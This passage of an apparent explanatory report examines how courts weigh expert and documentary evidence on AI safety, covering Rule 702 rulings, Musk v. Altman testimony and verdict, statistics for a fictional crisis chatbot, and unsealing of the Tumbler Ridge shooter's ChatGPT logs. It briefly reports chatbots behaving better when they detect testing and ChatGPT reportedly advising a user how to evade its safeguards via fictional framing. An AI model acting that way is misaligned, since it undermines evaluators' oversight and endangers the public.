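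But even when few studies exist, an expert cannot ignore some of them. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another California appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He relied on a single clinical trial, admitted that its result could have been due to chance, and did not consider other human studies that had found no link.

Kuhl's treatment of one expert, Gary Goldfield, shows how she decided which expert testimony to admit. Goldfield reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. The criteria include the strength of the association, whether the exposure came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. The companies objected that he had lumped together different apps and different mental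 health problems. On the second point, they relied on the New York judge's acetaminophen ruling, which had criticized an expert for analyzing autism and ADHD together. Kuhl found that case too different to follow. Ten months later, the Second Circuit rejected the New York judge's reasoning on that point because epidemiologists often analyze several outcomes at once.

Kuhl did exclude Goldfield's opinion that the companies "knew or should have known" that children were especially vulnerable, which the companies had argued was outside his expertise. But she let him use their internal documents to support his other opinions. If judges in AI cases do the same, an expert could use a developer's unpublished tests to explain how a chatbot behaves, but could not tell jurors what the developer's executives knew. The plaintiff's lawyers would have to prove that through documents and other witnesses.

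In the federal social media cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on experts for the Breathitt County school district's trial. Eslinger (2026), in *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*, reports that in February she refused to block six experts on the disruption and costs that the apps had allegedly caused in schools. On March 30 she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' own experts. According to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026), the companies therefore could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. The case settled before any jury heard the remaining experts.

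The March ruling matters to AI developers because it shows that evidence of safety must also satisfy Rule 702. A developer can publish a reassuring figure in a system card without anyone's permission, but if its expert presents the same figure in federal court, the developer must show that it comes from sufficient data and a reliable method.

### How much to leave to the jury

Some defense lawyers think judges have become too lenient with expert evidence. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarizes an article by three of the firm's attorneys about the federal social media cases. They argue that Gonzalez Rogers left basic questions of reliability to the jury, the mistake the 2023 amendment was supposed to end. In their view, she should have worried more about experts who relied on general research about social media without connecting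 it to particular features. They contrast her rulings with recent cases about Sig Sauer pistols and the blood pressure drug valsartan, where judges looked closely at the experts' reasoning and excluded the experts.

*Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026) similarly criticizes the acetaminophen decision, arguing that courts still misunderstand who has to prove reliability.

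In response to this criticism, the Second Circuit agreed that judges must take a "hard look" at how an expert applied a method. But the side offering the expert has to prove only that the opinion is reliable, which is a lower standard than proving it correct, and the committee that wrote the 2023 amendment said so. The trial judge had gone further. For example, she criticized the plaintiffs' main expert, the Harvard epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli, because none of his studies recorded the exact doses that pregnant women took. Observational studies rarely have that information, and other scientists in the field use the number of days as a substitute.

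She had also objected to a study that found the risk of ADHD to be 2.43 times as high after exposure, because she thought its wide confidence interval, 1.41 to 4.21, undercut its reliability. The Second Circuit held that the width was something for a jury to weigh and no reason to reject the study altogether. But it upheld the exclusion of one expert who had not properly weighed the Bradford Hill factors, and of another who could not explain how he had arrived at a danger threshold of 28 days' use.

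The two appeals courts differ less than the lawyers' arguments suggest. Both examined whether the expert's reasons would satisfy other specialists. Engilis's oncologist gave almost no reasons for ruling out obesity, while Baccarelli explained his choices and acknowledged the weaknesses of his studies. But judges find it hard to examine an expert's reasoning without judging the conclusion. Lowenstein's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* quotes Judge Adalberto Jordan, of a third federal appeals court, who called the line between the two "unintelligible" during a hearing in October 2025. The acetaminophen decision binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so a federal court in Manhattan might admit an AI expert's testimony while one in San Francisco excludes it.

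### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Gonzalez Rogers also had to decide what an AI safety expert could tell a jury. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. His expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI asked her to exclude all four of Russell's opinions. She ruled on March 25, 2026, in the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

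| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | He was qualified, and the opinion was relevant to Musk's case |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted | It could help the jury even though he had not assessed OpenAI's own safety practices |
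| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Admitted | He had long experience in the field and cited massive private investment |
| The risks could become catastrophic if they are not adequately addressed | Excluded | He cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which could unfairly prejudice the jury |

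OpenAI objected that Russell had only his own word and an anonymous news article to support the third opinion. The judge disagreed, because Russell had also worked on AI safety policy and had pointed to the scale of investment. Russell had much less support for the fourth opinion. OpenAI called the extinction estimates unsourced hearsay that he had not analyzed, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert can't be a mere "conduit" for other people's statements. The judge added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

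The judge did not find that the risk of extinction was low, or that Russell was wrong to worry about it. An expert who had worked out an estimate and could defend the method would have a better chance of getting it before a jury, although a judge might still think that talk of extinction would distract jurors from a dispute about charitable commitments. She left room to revisit her rulings if the other side "opens the door" by raising the excluded subject first.

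The same order admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI accused Wazzan of picking convenient factors. The judge said this objection affected how much weight the estimate deserved, and left that to the jury. Wazzan had explained his four factors, which included Musk's share of the early funding and an ownership split that the founders had discussed in 2017. OpenAI's lawyers could question him about each factor, whereas Russell could not have defended extinction estimates that he had neither made nor analyzed.

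Russell's three admitted opinions would not have tested any of OpenAI's safety claims. He had not examined the company's practices, and the judge admitted the opinions because they helped explain the stakes of Musk's dispute with OpenAI. In a suit over the fictional crisis chatbot, a general opinion that AI can malfunction would help little. The jury would need to hear from someone who had tested that chatbot.

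### The crisis chatbot under Rule 702

The fictional developer bases its "over 99%" claim on 3 failures in 1,000 short conversations, and the outsider found 12 failures in 200 long ones. Suppose each side calls the person who ran its test to testify.

**Precision.** Each expert would have to say how far chance could have affected the result. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. To find the upper limit for the developer's test, the expert looks for the failure rate *p* at which 3 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time:

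P(3 or fewer failures in 1,000 conversations, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.025.

The answer is about 0.9%. The lower limit, which comes from the chance of seeing 3 or more failures, is about 0.06%. For the outsider's test, the same method gives an interval of about 3% to 10%.

A common shortcut is to take the observed rate, *p*, plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of conversations. This works badly when failures are rare. For the developer's test, it produces a range from −0.04% to 0.64%, but a failure rate cannot be negative, and the upper limit is too low. An expert who used it here would give the other side an easy argument that the opinion failed part (d) of the rule.

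The developer's whole interval is below 1%, so its test supports the "over 99%" claim for short conversations like the ones it ran. The outsider's whole interval is above 1%. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If both tests had the same underlying failure rate, we would expect about 2.5 of the 15 total failures to fall among the 200 long conversations, and the probability of 12 or more would be less than one in a million. Conversation length could explain the difference, as could differences in the prompts or the grading.

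These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. The outsider might instead have written 20 scripts and run each ten times. If conversations from the same script tend to turn out alike, with a correlation of 0.5, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 conversations then provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 0.8% to 19%, which now includes failure rates below 1%. Under the acetaminophen decision, a wide interval would not be enough to exclude the outsider's expert. Ignoring the repetition and reporting 3% to 10% would be a worse problem, because the expert would have misapplied the method.

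**Errors in the grading.** The known error rate in *Daubert* is the error rate of the expert's method, not how often the chatbot fails. Many AI tests use a second AI model to grade the replies. If the outsider's grading model wrongly flags 2% of safe conversations and misses 10% of unsafe ones, the true failure rate would be about (6% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 4.5%, or 9 conversations instead of 12.

That grading model could not have produced the developer's result, because it would have flagged about 20 of 1,000 perfectly safe conversations and the developer counted only 3 failures. The two sides must therefore have graded differently, which may explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 6%. To find out, clinicians could grade both sets of transcripts by one written standard, and the experts could report how often the clinicians disagreed. An expert who had never compared the grading model with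 human judgment would struggle to show that the method was reliable.

The other side's expert should be able to repeat the test and get a similar failure rate, though the number of failures need not be exactly 12. The outsider should also have saved every transcript, in case the developer retires the model.

The developer's lawyers would ask who wrote the prompts and how many others the outsider had tried. If the 200 conversations were the worst of 2,000, the 6% figure would be badly misleading. The figure would be much more credible if the outsider had fixed the scripts and grading rules before running anything. The Second Circuit did not consider it cherry-picking for an expert to prefer one study to another for "a coherent, scientifically plausible reason". The developer's expert would need such a reason for relying only on short conversations. If the developer had also tested long conversations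 and its expert did not mention those tests, the expert would look like the one in *Onglyza* who passed over the unhelpful studies.

**Fit.** The advertised figure describes real conversations, which neither test measured. Whether the claim is true depends on what share of real crisis conversations are long. Taking both measured rates at face value, if 10% are long, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.87%, and the claim is true. If 20% are long, the rate is 1.44%, and the claim is false. The claim becomes false when the share exceeds about 12%. The outsider cannot know the real share, but the developer's user logs could show it.

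Both tests could also be too favorable to the chatbot if it detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. Under the committee's notes on Rule 702, judges may consider whether an expert "has adequately accounted for obvious alternative explanations". Developers have described chatbots behaving differently under testing in their own system cards, so an expert could hardly call this explanation far-fetched. An expert could check for it by comparing the simulated conversations with a sample of real ones. Christen noted that experts do not have to eliminate every other explanation, but they must give sound reasons for rejecting one.

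**General acceptance.** No method for testing chatbots with users in crisis has become standard, but simulated conversations are common, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from conversations of several turns. In the acetaminophen case, Johnson & Johnson criticized the plaintiffs' experts for relying on studies of symptoms instead of diagnoses. The Second Circuit pointed out that the company's own scientists had used such studies in an internal review. A developer that publishes results from simulated conversations would have similar trouble arguing that the method is unscientific when the outsider uses it.

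A judge would probably admit both experts if they testified only about what they had measured, which was short conversations for the developer's expert and long ones for the outsider's. If either offered an overall failure rate for real users without data on how long real conversations last, the analytical gap between the data and the opinion would be hard to defend.

**Causation.** A family suing over a death would need an expert to show general causation, meaning that dangerous replies can contribute to suicide. A failure rate alone would not show this. Researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal people to such replies in an experiment, so the expert would depend on observational studies, case reports and research on related subjects. Under *Garner*, that evidence might be enough in California. A federal judge could be less willing to accept it, although Christen recognized that clinical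 experience may carry more weight when a disease is rare and little studied.

A second expert opinion would have to address specific causation, or whether the chatbot contributed to this person's death. A psychiatrist could use the same method as Engilis's oncologist and consider depression, conflict at home, medication and earlier suicide attempts. A court would probably exclude the testimony of a psychiatrist who had not read the medical records and the full conversations.

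### Reports and software output without an expert

Lawyers usually can't give the jury a published evaluation without calling the person who did the work, because the report is hearsay. Several rulings in the Northern District of California's order in the Musk case show the difficulty. OpenAI wanted to show that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its restructuring, but the judge excluded their press releases and letters because nobody from either office would be in court to answer questions. She also barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal and that the company had relied on the investigation. They could say only that OpenAI had consulted lawyers.

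By the same reasoning, a developer that wanted to tell jurors an outside evaluator had found its model safe would normally need someone from the evaluator to testify. A plaintiff who wanted to use an evaluator's criticism would too. An expert may consider an evaluator's report if specialists in the field reasonably rely on that kind of material, but must also do some analysis of their own, as Russell's fourth opinion shows.

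A plaintiff can use a developer's system card as evidence against the developer, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when the opponent offers them. But the developer usually can't offer the same card to prove that the card's figures are right. It has to call a witness who can explain the tests, and the plaintiff's lawyers can then question that witness about what the card left out.

A lawyer could have an AI model grade 20,000 chat logs and give the court the total without calling an expert to explain how the grading worked. A committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to deal with such cases. Under the proposed rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same evidence would have to meet them coming from a human witness. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

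The rule would affect the lawyer's tally but probably not the logs, because the plaintiff offers a log of what a chatbot wrote to a teenager as a record of what happened, not as an expert's conclusion. The rule would change little for a party that calls a qualified expert to present the tally, because Rule 702 already covers that testimony.

The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 until February 2026. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because the remaining steps include approval by the Supreme Court and a period for Congress to object. Until the rule takes effect, a judge can require evidence under Rule 901 that the software produces an accurate result. Rule 901 mainly concerns whether evidence is genuine, and it is easier to satisfy than Rule 702.

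## Trial, settlement and public access

At trial, the people responsible for the documents have to explain them under oath and answer the other side's questions. The judge and jury then reach a decision, but only on what the legal claims require, which may not include whether a product is safe. The best example so far in AI is *Musk v. Altman*, which a federal court in Oakland, California, heard in April and May 2026. Over three weeks, OpenAI's founders, former directors and former staff testified about how its leaders had run the company, including how they had handled safety, but the case ended on a question about dates.

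### Testimony about OpenAI's safety process

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by building a for-profit company around the nonprofit. Safety was relevant because the mission he said they had abandoned included developing AI safely.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified on the eighth day. Her team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. Another team, Superalignment, worked on keeping AI under human control. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had disbanded both teams and let their members look for other jobs in the company. She left at the end of 2024 because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She also said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products.

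This was first-hand evidence about staffing and priorities, but weaker evidence about the models, since a company can close a team and move its tasks elsewhere. Finding out whether the models became less safe would require comparing test results from before and after, and the trial was not about that.

Two former directors who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 testified by video. Tasha McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and blamed Altman's behavior for repeated crises. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Helen Toner cited a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. If they were right, a statement that OpenAI's board oversaw safety could have been literally true but of little use to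 the public, because the directors depended on Altman for information.

The most specific allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. *The Wall Street Journal* had already published a version of this story in March 2025. It reported that Altman had told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department considered a review unnecessary, and that the company's top lawyer denied having said so. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told *The New York Times* a similar story about the earlier GPT-4, which he said Microsoft had tested in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

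Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that the GPT-4 Turbo allegation was true. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model was safe. Because he was only assuming the allegation was true, his answer was not evidence for it. His opinion was about whether Altman had been honest with his board, so it did not depend on whether GPT-4 Turbo was safe.

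### What questioning added

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also said that he later changed course and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His explanation is consistent with his still believing the memo but thinking that the collapse of OpenAI would be worse. Someone who had read only the letter might think that he had withdrawn the accusation.

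Cross-examination also helped OpenAI. A defense lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her concession partly supported OpenAI's argument that it had created the for-profit company to raise money it could not have raised otherwise.

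Schizer told the jury that he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. When a defense lawyer suggested that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to judge a board. The lawyer then pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

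When Altman testified, he rejected earlier testimony that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Jurors can't do much with a denial like that. In a 2006 review of experiments on lie detection, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Questioning is more useful when the lawyer can confront the witness with a document, as with Sutskever's memo. If a developer's witness testified that a chatbot had passed all its crisis tests, the plaintiff's lawyer could challenge that claim much more effectively with the transcripts of a failed test.

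Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that each side in the Oakland trial accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence or arguing at length about it. When jurors asked questions about AI safety, she refused to let the lawyers respond. She said outside the jury's presence that a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

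### A verdict about timing

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18 and reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. They found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and he filed in 2024. He said he had realized only in late 2022 that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, but the jury concluded that the three years had started much earlier.

The verdict was advisory. Federal judges decide claims for equitable remedies, such as making a trustee give up profits, but may ask a jury for advice. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advice immediately and dismissed all the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*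 (2026). Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

Because the suit was filed too late, the jury did not have to decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. It made no finding about the disbanded teams, the review of GPT-4 Turbo or Altman's honesty with the board. People who followed the trial learned a good deal about all three, but they have to weigh the testimony themselves.

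Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult, because when the three years began is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. A successful appeal would revive only the dispute over the charitable trust.

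### Why the judge kept out investigations and articles

Two months before the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on what the jury could hear. Her reasons, given in the Northern District of California's pretrial order, are relevant to whether a court would give weight to an outside evaluator's report.

She excluded the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal, partly to save time. If OpenAI had used it to strengthen its position, Musk would have been entitled to attack it, and the court would have needed "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk had also objected that OpenAI had disclosed privileged findings selectively.

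The decisions by the attorneys general on OpenAI's restructuring raised a similar problem. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with both offices, but not how the negotiations ended, because Musk's lawyers would have had no chance to question the other participants. California's written agreement with OpenAI also specified that it had no effect on any other case.

The judge also excluded evidence that Musk wanted to use, a series of social media posts from May 17, 2024, in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The judge did not name the executive, but the date matches the posts of Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team and complained that safety had lost out to products. The posts were hearsay if used to prove that the complaint was true. Musk argued that he needed them instead to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial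 turn any sooner. The judge rejected this because Musk had already hired lawyers in 2023 to look into the matter.

The judge also excluded a March 28, 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal and return, which contained the account of Altman, Murati and the safety review. Musk's lawyers had quoted from it while questioning McCauley in her deposition, and the judge excluded those passages of the deposition too, calling them a "backdoor". To prove what Altman had said to Murati, Musk needed testimony from someone who had been part of the conversation. But Toner and McCauley could be asked about an article they had written together for *The Economist*, because they were there to answer for their own words.

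These rulings also limit what can substitute for an evaluator's testimony. Suppose an evaluator reports that the fictional crisis chatbot fails in 6% of long conversations, but the report's author does not testify. The plaintiff could not prove the 6% failure rate by reading the report aloud to one of the developer's engineers and asking for comment. If the report were favorable to the developer, a judge might stop the developer's witnesses from even mentioning that an independent group had tested the chatbot.

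If the evaluator had sent the report to the developer three months before a user's death, the plaintiff could still use it to show that the developer had received a warning. That use is not hearsay, because it doesn't depend on whether the 6% figure was correct. A warning is relevant in a negligence case, though the judge would tell jurors to consider the report only as evidence of the warning.

A government evaluator's report might be easier to admit as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) exempts factual findings from a public office's "legally authorized investigation" from the hearsay rule in civil cases, unless the circumstances suggest the findings are untrustworthy. The parties could dispute whether a voluntary test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation counts as such an investigation. No equivalent exception covers reports by private groups such as METR. A witness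 from such a group would have to defend, in court or at a deposition, choices that a published report may cover in one sentence.

### How few cases reach trial

Very few plaintiffs question a witness in front of a jury. The law professor Marc Galanter calculated in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that 11.5% of federal civil cases that ended in 1962 had gone to trial, but only 1.8% of those that ended in 2002. The number of trials fell by about a fifth while the number of cases grew fivefold. More recently, the share of cases going to trial has been around 1% or lower.

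Settlement explains much of this, but judges also dismiss many cases and plaintiffs abandon others. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanier, in *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (2009), found that about 67% of the cases they examined from two federal courts had settled. The rate varied widely by type of case. In the federal court based in Philadelphia, 87% of injury suits settled. That figure is more relevant to families suing over a chatbot.

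At a trial rate of 1.8%, the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco would produce about 0.6 trials. That estimate is probably too low, because judges who coordinate many similar cases usually schedule test trials. But scheduling a trial does not guarantee a verdict, as the social media cases in Los Angeles showed.

The cases that settle may also be the ones with the worst evidence. If a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, the claim is worth $4 million on average. If a trial would cost the plaintiff $1 million and the developer $2 million, the plaintiff should accept anything above $3 million, and the developer should pay anything up to $6 million. But if the trial would also make public a damaging test result, and the developer expects this to cost it another $20 million in new lawsuits, it should pay up to $26 million to settle. Some plaintiffs refuse because they want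 a public verdict, but a higher offer is much harder to turn down. The trials that do happen are therefore a poor sample for judging how developers behave.

### What a confidential settlement leaves public

Parties to an ordinary civil case can usually settle without a judge's approval. They sign a contract in which the defendant typically pays money, admits nothing and gets a promise of confidentiality, then tell the court the case is over. Protective orders often require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the documents they received in discovery. The defendant might also promise to change its product, but outsiders would not know what it had promised or be able to check whether it complied.

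After Megan Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google, the public had her allegations and the judge's early rulings. It does not know how much the companies paid or how often Character.AI had responded dangerously to other teenagers. Character Technologies' own records might have answered the second question at trial.

In Florida, where Garcia sued, the Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard", meaning a product or other thing that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. It also makes any part of a settlement that conceals such a hazard unenforceable, and it lets news organizations challenge violations. The law's effect is limited because someone has to suspect that a hazard exists before they can challenge the agreement that hides it, and a developer could argue that its chatbot has been fixed and is no longer a hazard.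 Federal courts, including the one that heard Garcia's case, may apply their own sealing rules instead.

Class action settlements are more open because a judge has to approve them on behalf of the class members, most of whom take no part in the negotiations. When Anthropic settled a copyright suit by authors in 2025, the public could see that it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. But suits over injuries from chatbots are unlikely to become class actions for damages, because each user's history and injuries differ.

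### Sealing and the Tumbler Ridge chat logs

Even without a trial, documents can become public once a party attaches them to a court filing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from the same copyright suit against Anthropic, sets out the test that federal courts in the western states use. A party needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing closely related to the merits of the case, but only "good cause" to seal other filings. The court issued the order after the settlement, so a settlement does not necessarily end the public's claim to documents already in the court's file.

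Some judges have made it harder to request secrecy as a matter of routine. The *Standing Order Governing Administrative Motions to File Materials Under Seal* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, requires lawyers who appear before Judge Jon Tigar to name the standard that applies and explain why, with evidence where necessary. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers denied most of one group of sealing requests and let Musk redact a single sentence.

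The most important test of these rules in an AI safety case came in December 2026. On February 10 of that year, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province's government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the victims' suits accuse the company of failing to tell police about her chats. The province's premier, David Eby, has accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation. If that private process had produced a settlement, the chats might have stayed secret.

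OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases. It argued in September that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were in the province. That is probably true of evidence about the shooter's life, but less convincing for evidence about why OpenAI's staff banned the account without calling the police, since the company is based in San Francisco. Moving the cases would also limit the questioning. British Columbia's rules normally let a plaintiff examine one representative of a company for up to seven hours, while US federal rules normally allow ten depositions of that length.

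OpenAI and Altman asked the California court to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reasons to outweigh the public's interest in access. She called a "blanket" request especially inappropriate because the press had already described many of the conversations. *Mother Jones* had published two articles about them that fall, relying in part on unnamed sources. One reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and readers can check such reports against the logs.

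OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies can disclose users' electronic communications, but failed to show that the law covers ChatGPT. If other judges agree with her on that point, developers will have one less argument for withholding users' conversations.

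The plaintiffs themselves had asked for some redactions, including of possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley rejected that redaction because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are central to the case. She ordered the logs released on December 8, except for conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those conversations under seal.

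The exception is easy to defend because publishing working instructions could help the next attacker. That danger is specific, whereas OpenAI appealed to privacy law in general terms. The exception also means that the public will be able to read how ChatGPT talked to a troubled teenager but not see how much it helped her with weapons. Outsiders could not tell whether the advice would have worked or whether she could have found it in a library. An expert with access to the sealed conversations could answer both questions in a public summary without repeating the instructions, though readers would have to trust the expert. The same problem would arise in any case about a developer's claim that its model cannot help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, because the best evidence against the claim would be a conversation that no judge should publish.

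## How reliably courts have resolved scientific disputes

Nobody can measure how often courts get technical questions right, because most verdicts can't be checked against a better answer. In a few disputes, though, juries ruled while the science was incomplete and researchers later produced much stronger evidence. In 1960, for example, a jury found for R.J. Reynolds, apparently rejecting a link between smoking and cancer that the surgeon general accepted four years later. Some juries made the opposite mistake, accepting claims about the harms of breast implants and the drug Bendectin that later evidence didn't support. These cases became famous partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often courts err.

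### Silicone breast implants

Surgeons first used silicone breast implants in 1962, before US law required manufacturers to show that medical devices were safe. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million from Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, after finding that her implants had caused an autoimmune disease. Her lawyer had found internal documents in a company storage area, and the court sealed them. In December 1991 he used them again to win $7.3 million for another woman. According to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*, he then gave several of the documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had never seen them. A month later, the FDA asked manufacturers to stop selling the implants while it reviewed the new information.

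The lawsuits therefore gave the regulator evidence it had lacked, though seven years late. The documents were mainly about rupture and leakage. Many of Dow Corning's internal memos, which it released in February 1992, showed that the company had known for decades that silicone gel seeped out of the implants, but they did not show that the gel caused disease.

Juries sometimes assumed that silicone breast implants caused illness. In December 1992 a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million, although lawyers and expert witnesses admitted that her symptoms amounted to "a bad flu". *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation* (Schleiter, 2010) describes how her lawyer asked jurors to hold the manufacturer liable unless it could prove it had known its implants were safe. Many of the diagnoses came from doctors who worked closely with plaintiffs' lawyers. One doctor treated more than 4,700 women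 with implants, over 90% of them referred by lawyers, and concluded that the implants had harmed 93% of the women.

The number of implant lawsuits against Dow Corning rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to more than 12,000 two years later. In March 1994 it and two other companies signed a $3.75 billion settlement. The Los Angeles Times article *$3.75-Billion Settlement OKd in Implant Suits* called it the largest in a US product liability case. Women with certain illnesses could collect without proving that implants had caused them. Three months later, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a study that found no increased risk of connective-tissue disease, a group of illnesses that includes lupus and scleroderma. A Harvard study of nurses, published in June 1995, found no increased risk either. By then about 440,000 women had registered for the settlement, and Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy.

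Fifteen suits against Dow Corning had gone to trial by the end of 1995. The company won eight and lost six, and one had a split result. Some of that variation may reflect differences among the women and their legal claims. But silicone either can cause such diseases or it can't, and the trials did not produce a consistent answer.

A panel of four scientists appointed by the court reported in November 1998 that it had found no meaningful association between silicone breast implants and connective-tissue disease. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) reached substantially the same conclusion. The Institute's 13-member committee, which Congress had requested, accepted that some women with implants were very ill but found no evidence that the implants had made them ill. It did find frequent local problems, such as ruptures, painful hardening and repeat operations.

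Neither group could rule out a small effect. The court's panel combined about 20 studies, which together could have detected increases in risk of roughly 20% to 80%, depending on the disease. Later research has reopened part of the question. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, which was not at issue in the trials of the 1990s. Researchers have since confirmed the link, mainly for textured implants. Coroneos, Selber and colleagues (2019) found higher rates of several rare harms, including scleroderma, in the largest study of implant outcomes up to then, but cautioned that the associations needed checking against individual patients' data. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports for Systemic Symptoms in Women with Breast Implants* still describes the cause of many women's symptoms as unclear. Even if some of the plaintiffs' suspicions turn out to be right,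 the early verdicts went well beyond the evidence of their time.

### Bendectin

The evidence about Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, is much clearer. Merrell Dow and its predecessor sold it in the United States from 1956, and more than 30 million women took it worldwide. Families began suing in the 1970s, claiming it had caused birth defects. In 1985, a Cincinnati jury considered causation for about 1,180 claims together and found for the company. In 1987, a jury in Washington, D.C., awarded one family $95 million, and in 1991 a Texas jury awarded another $33.75 million.

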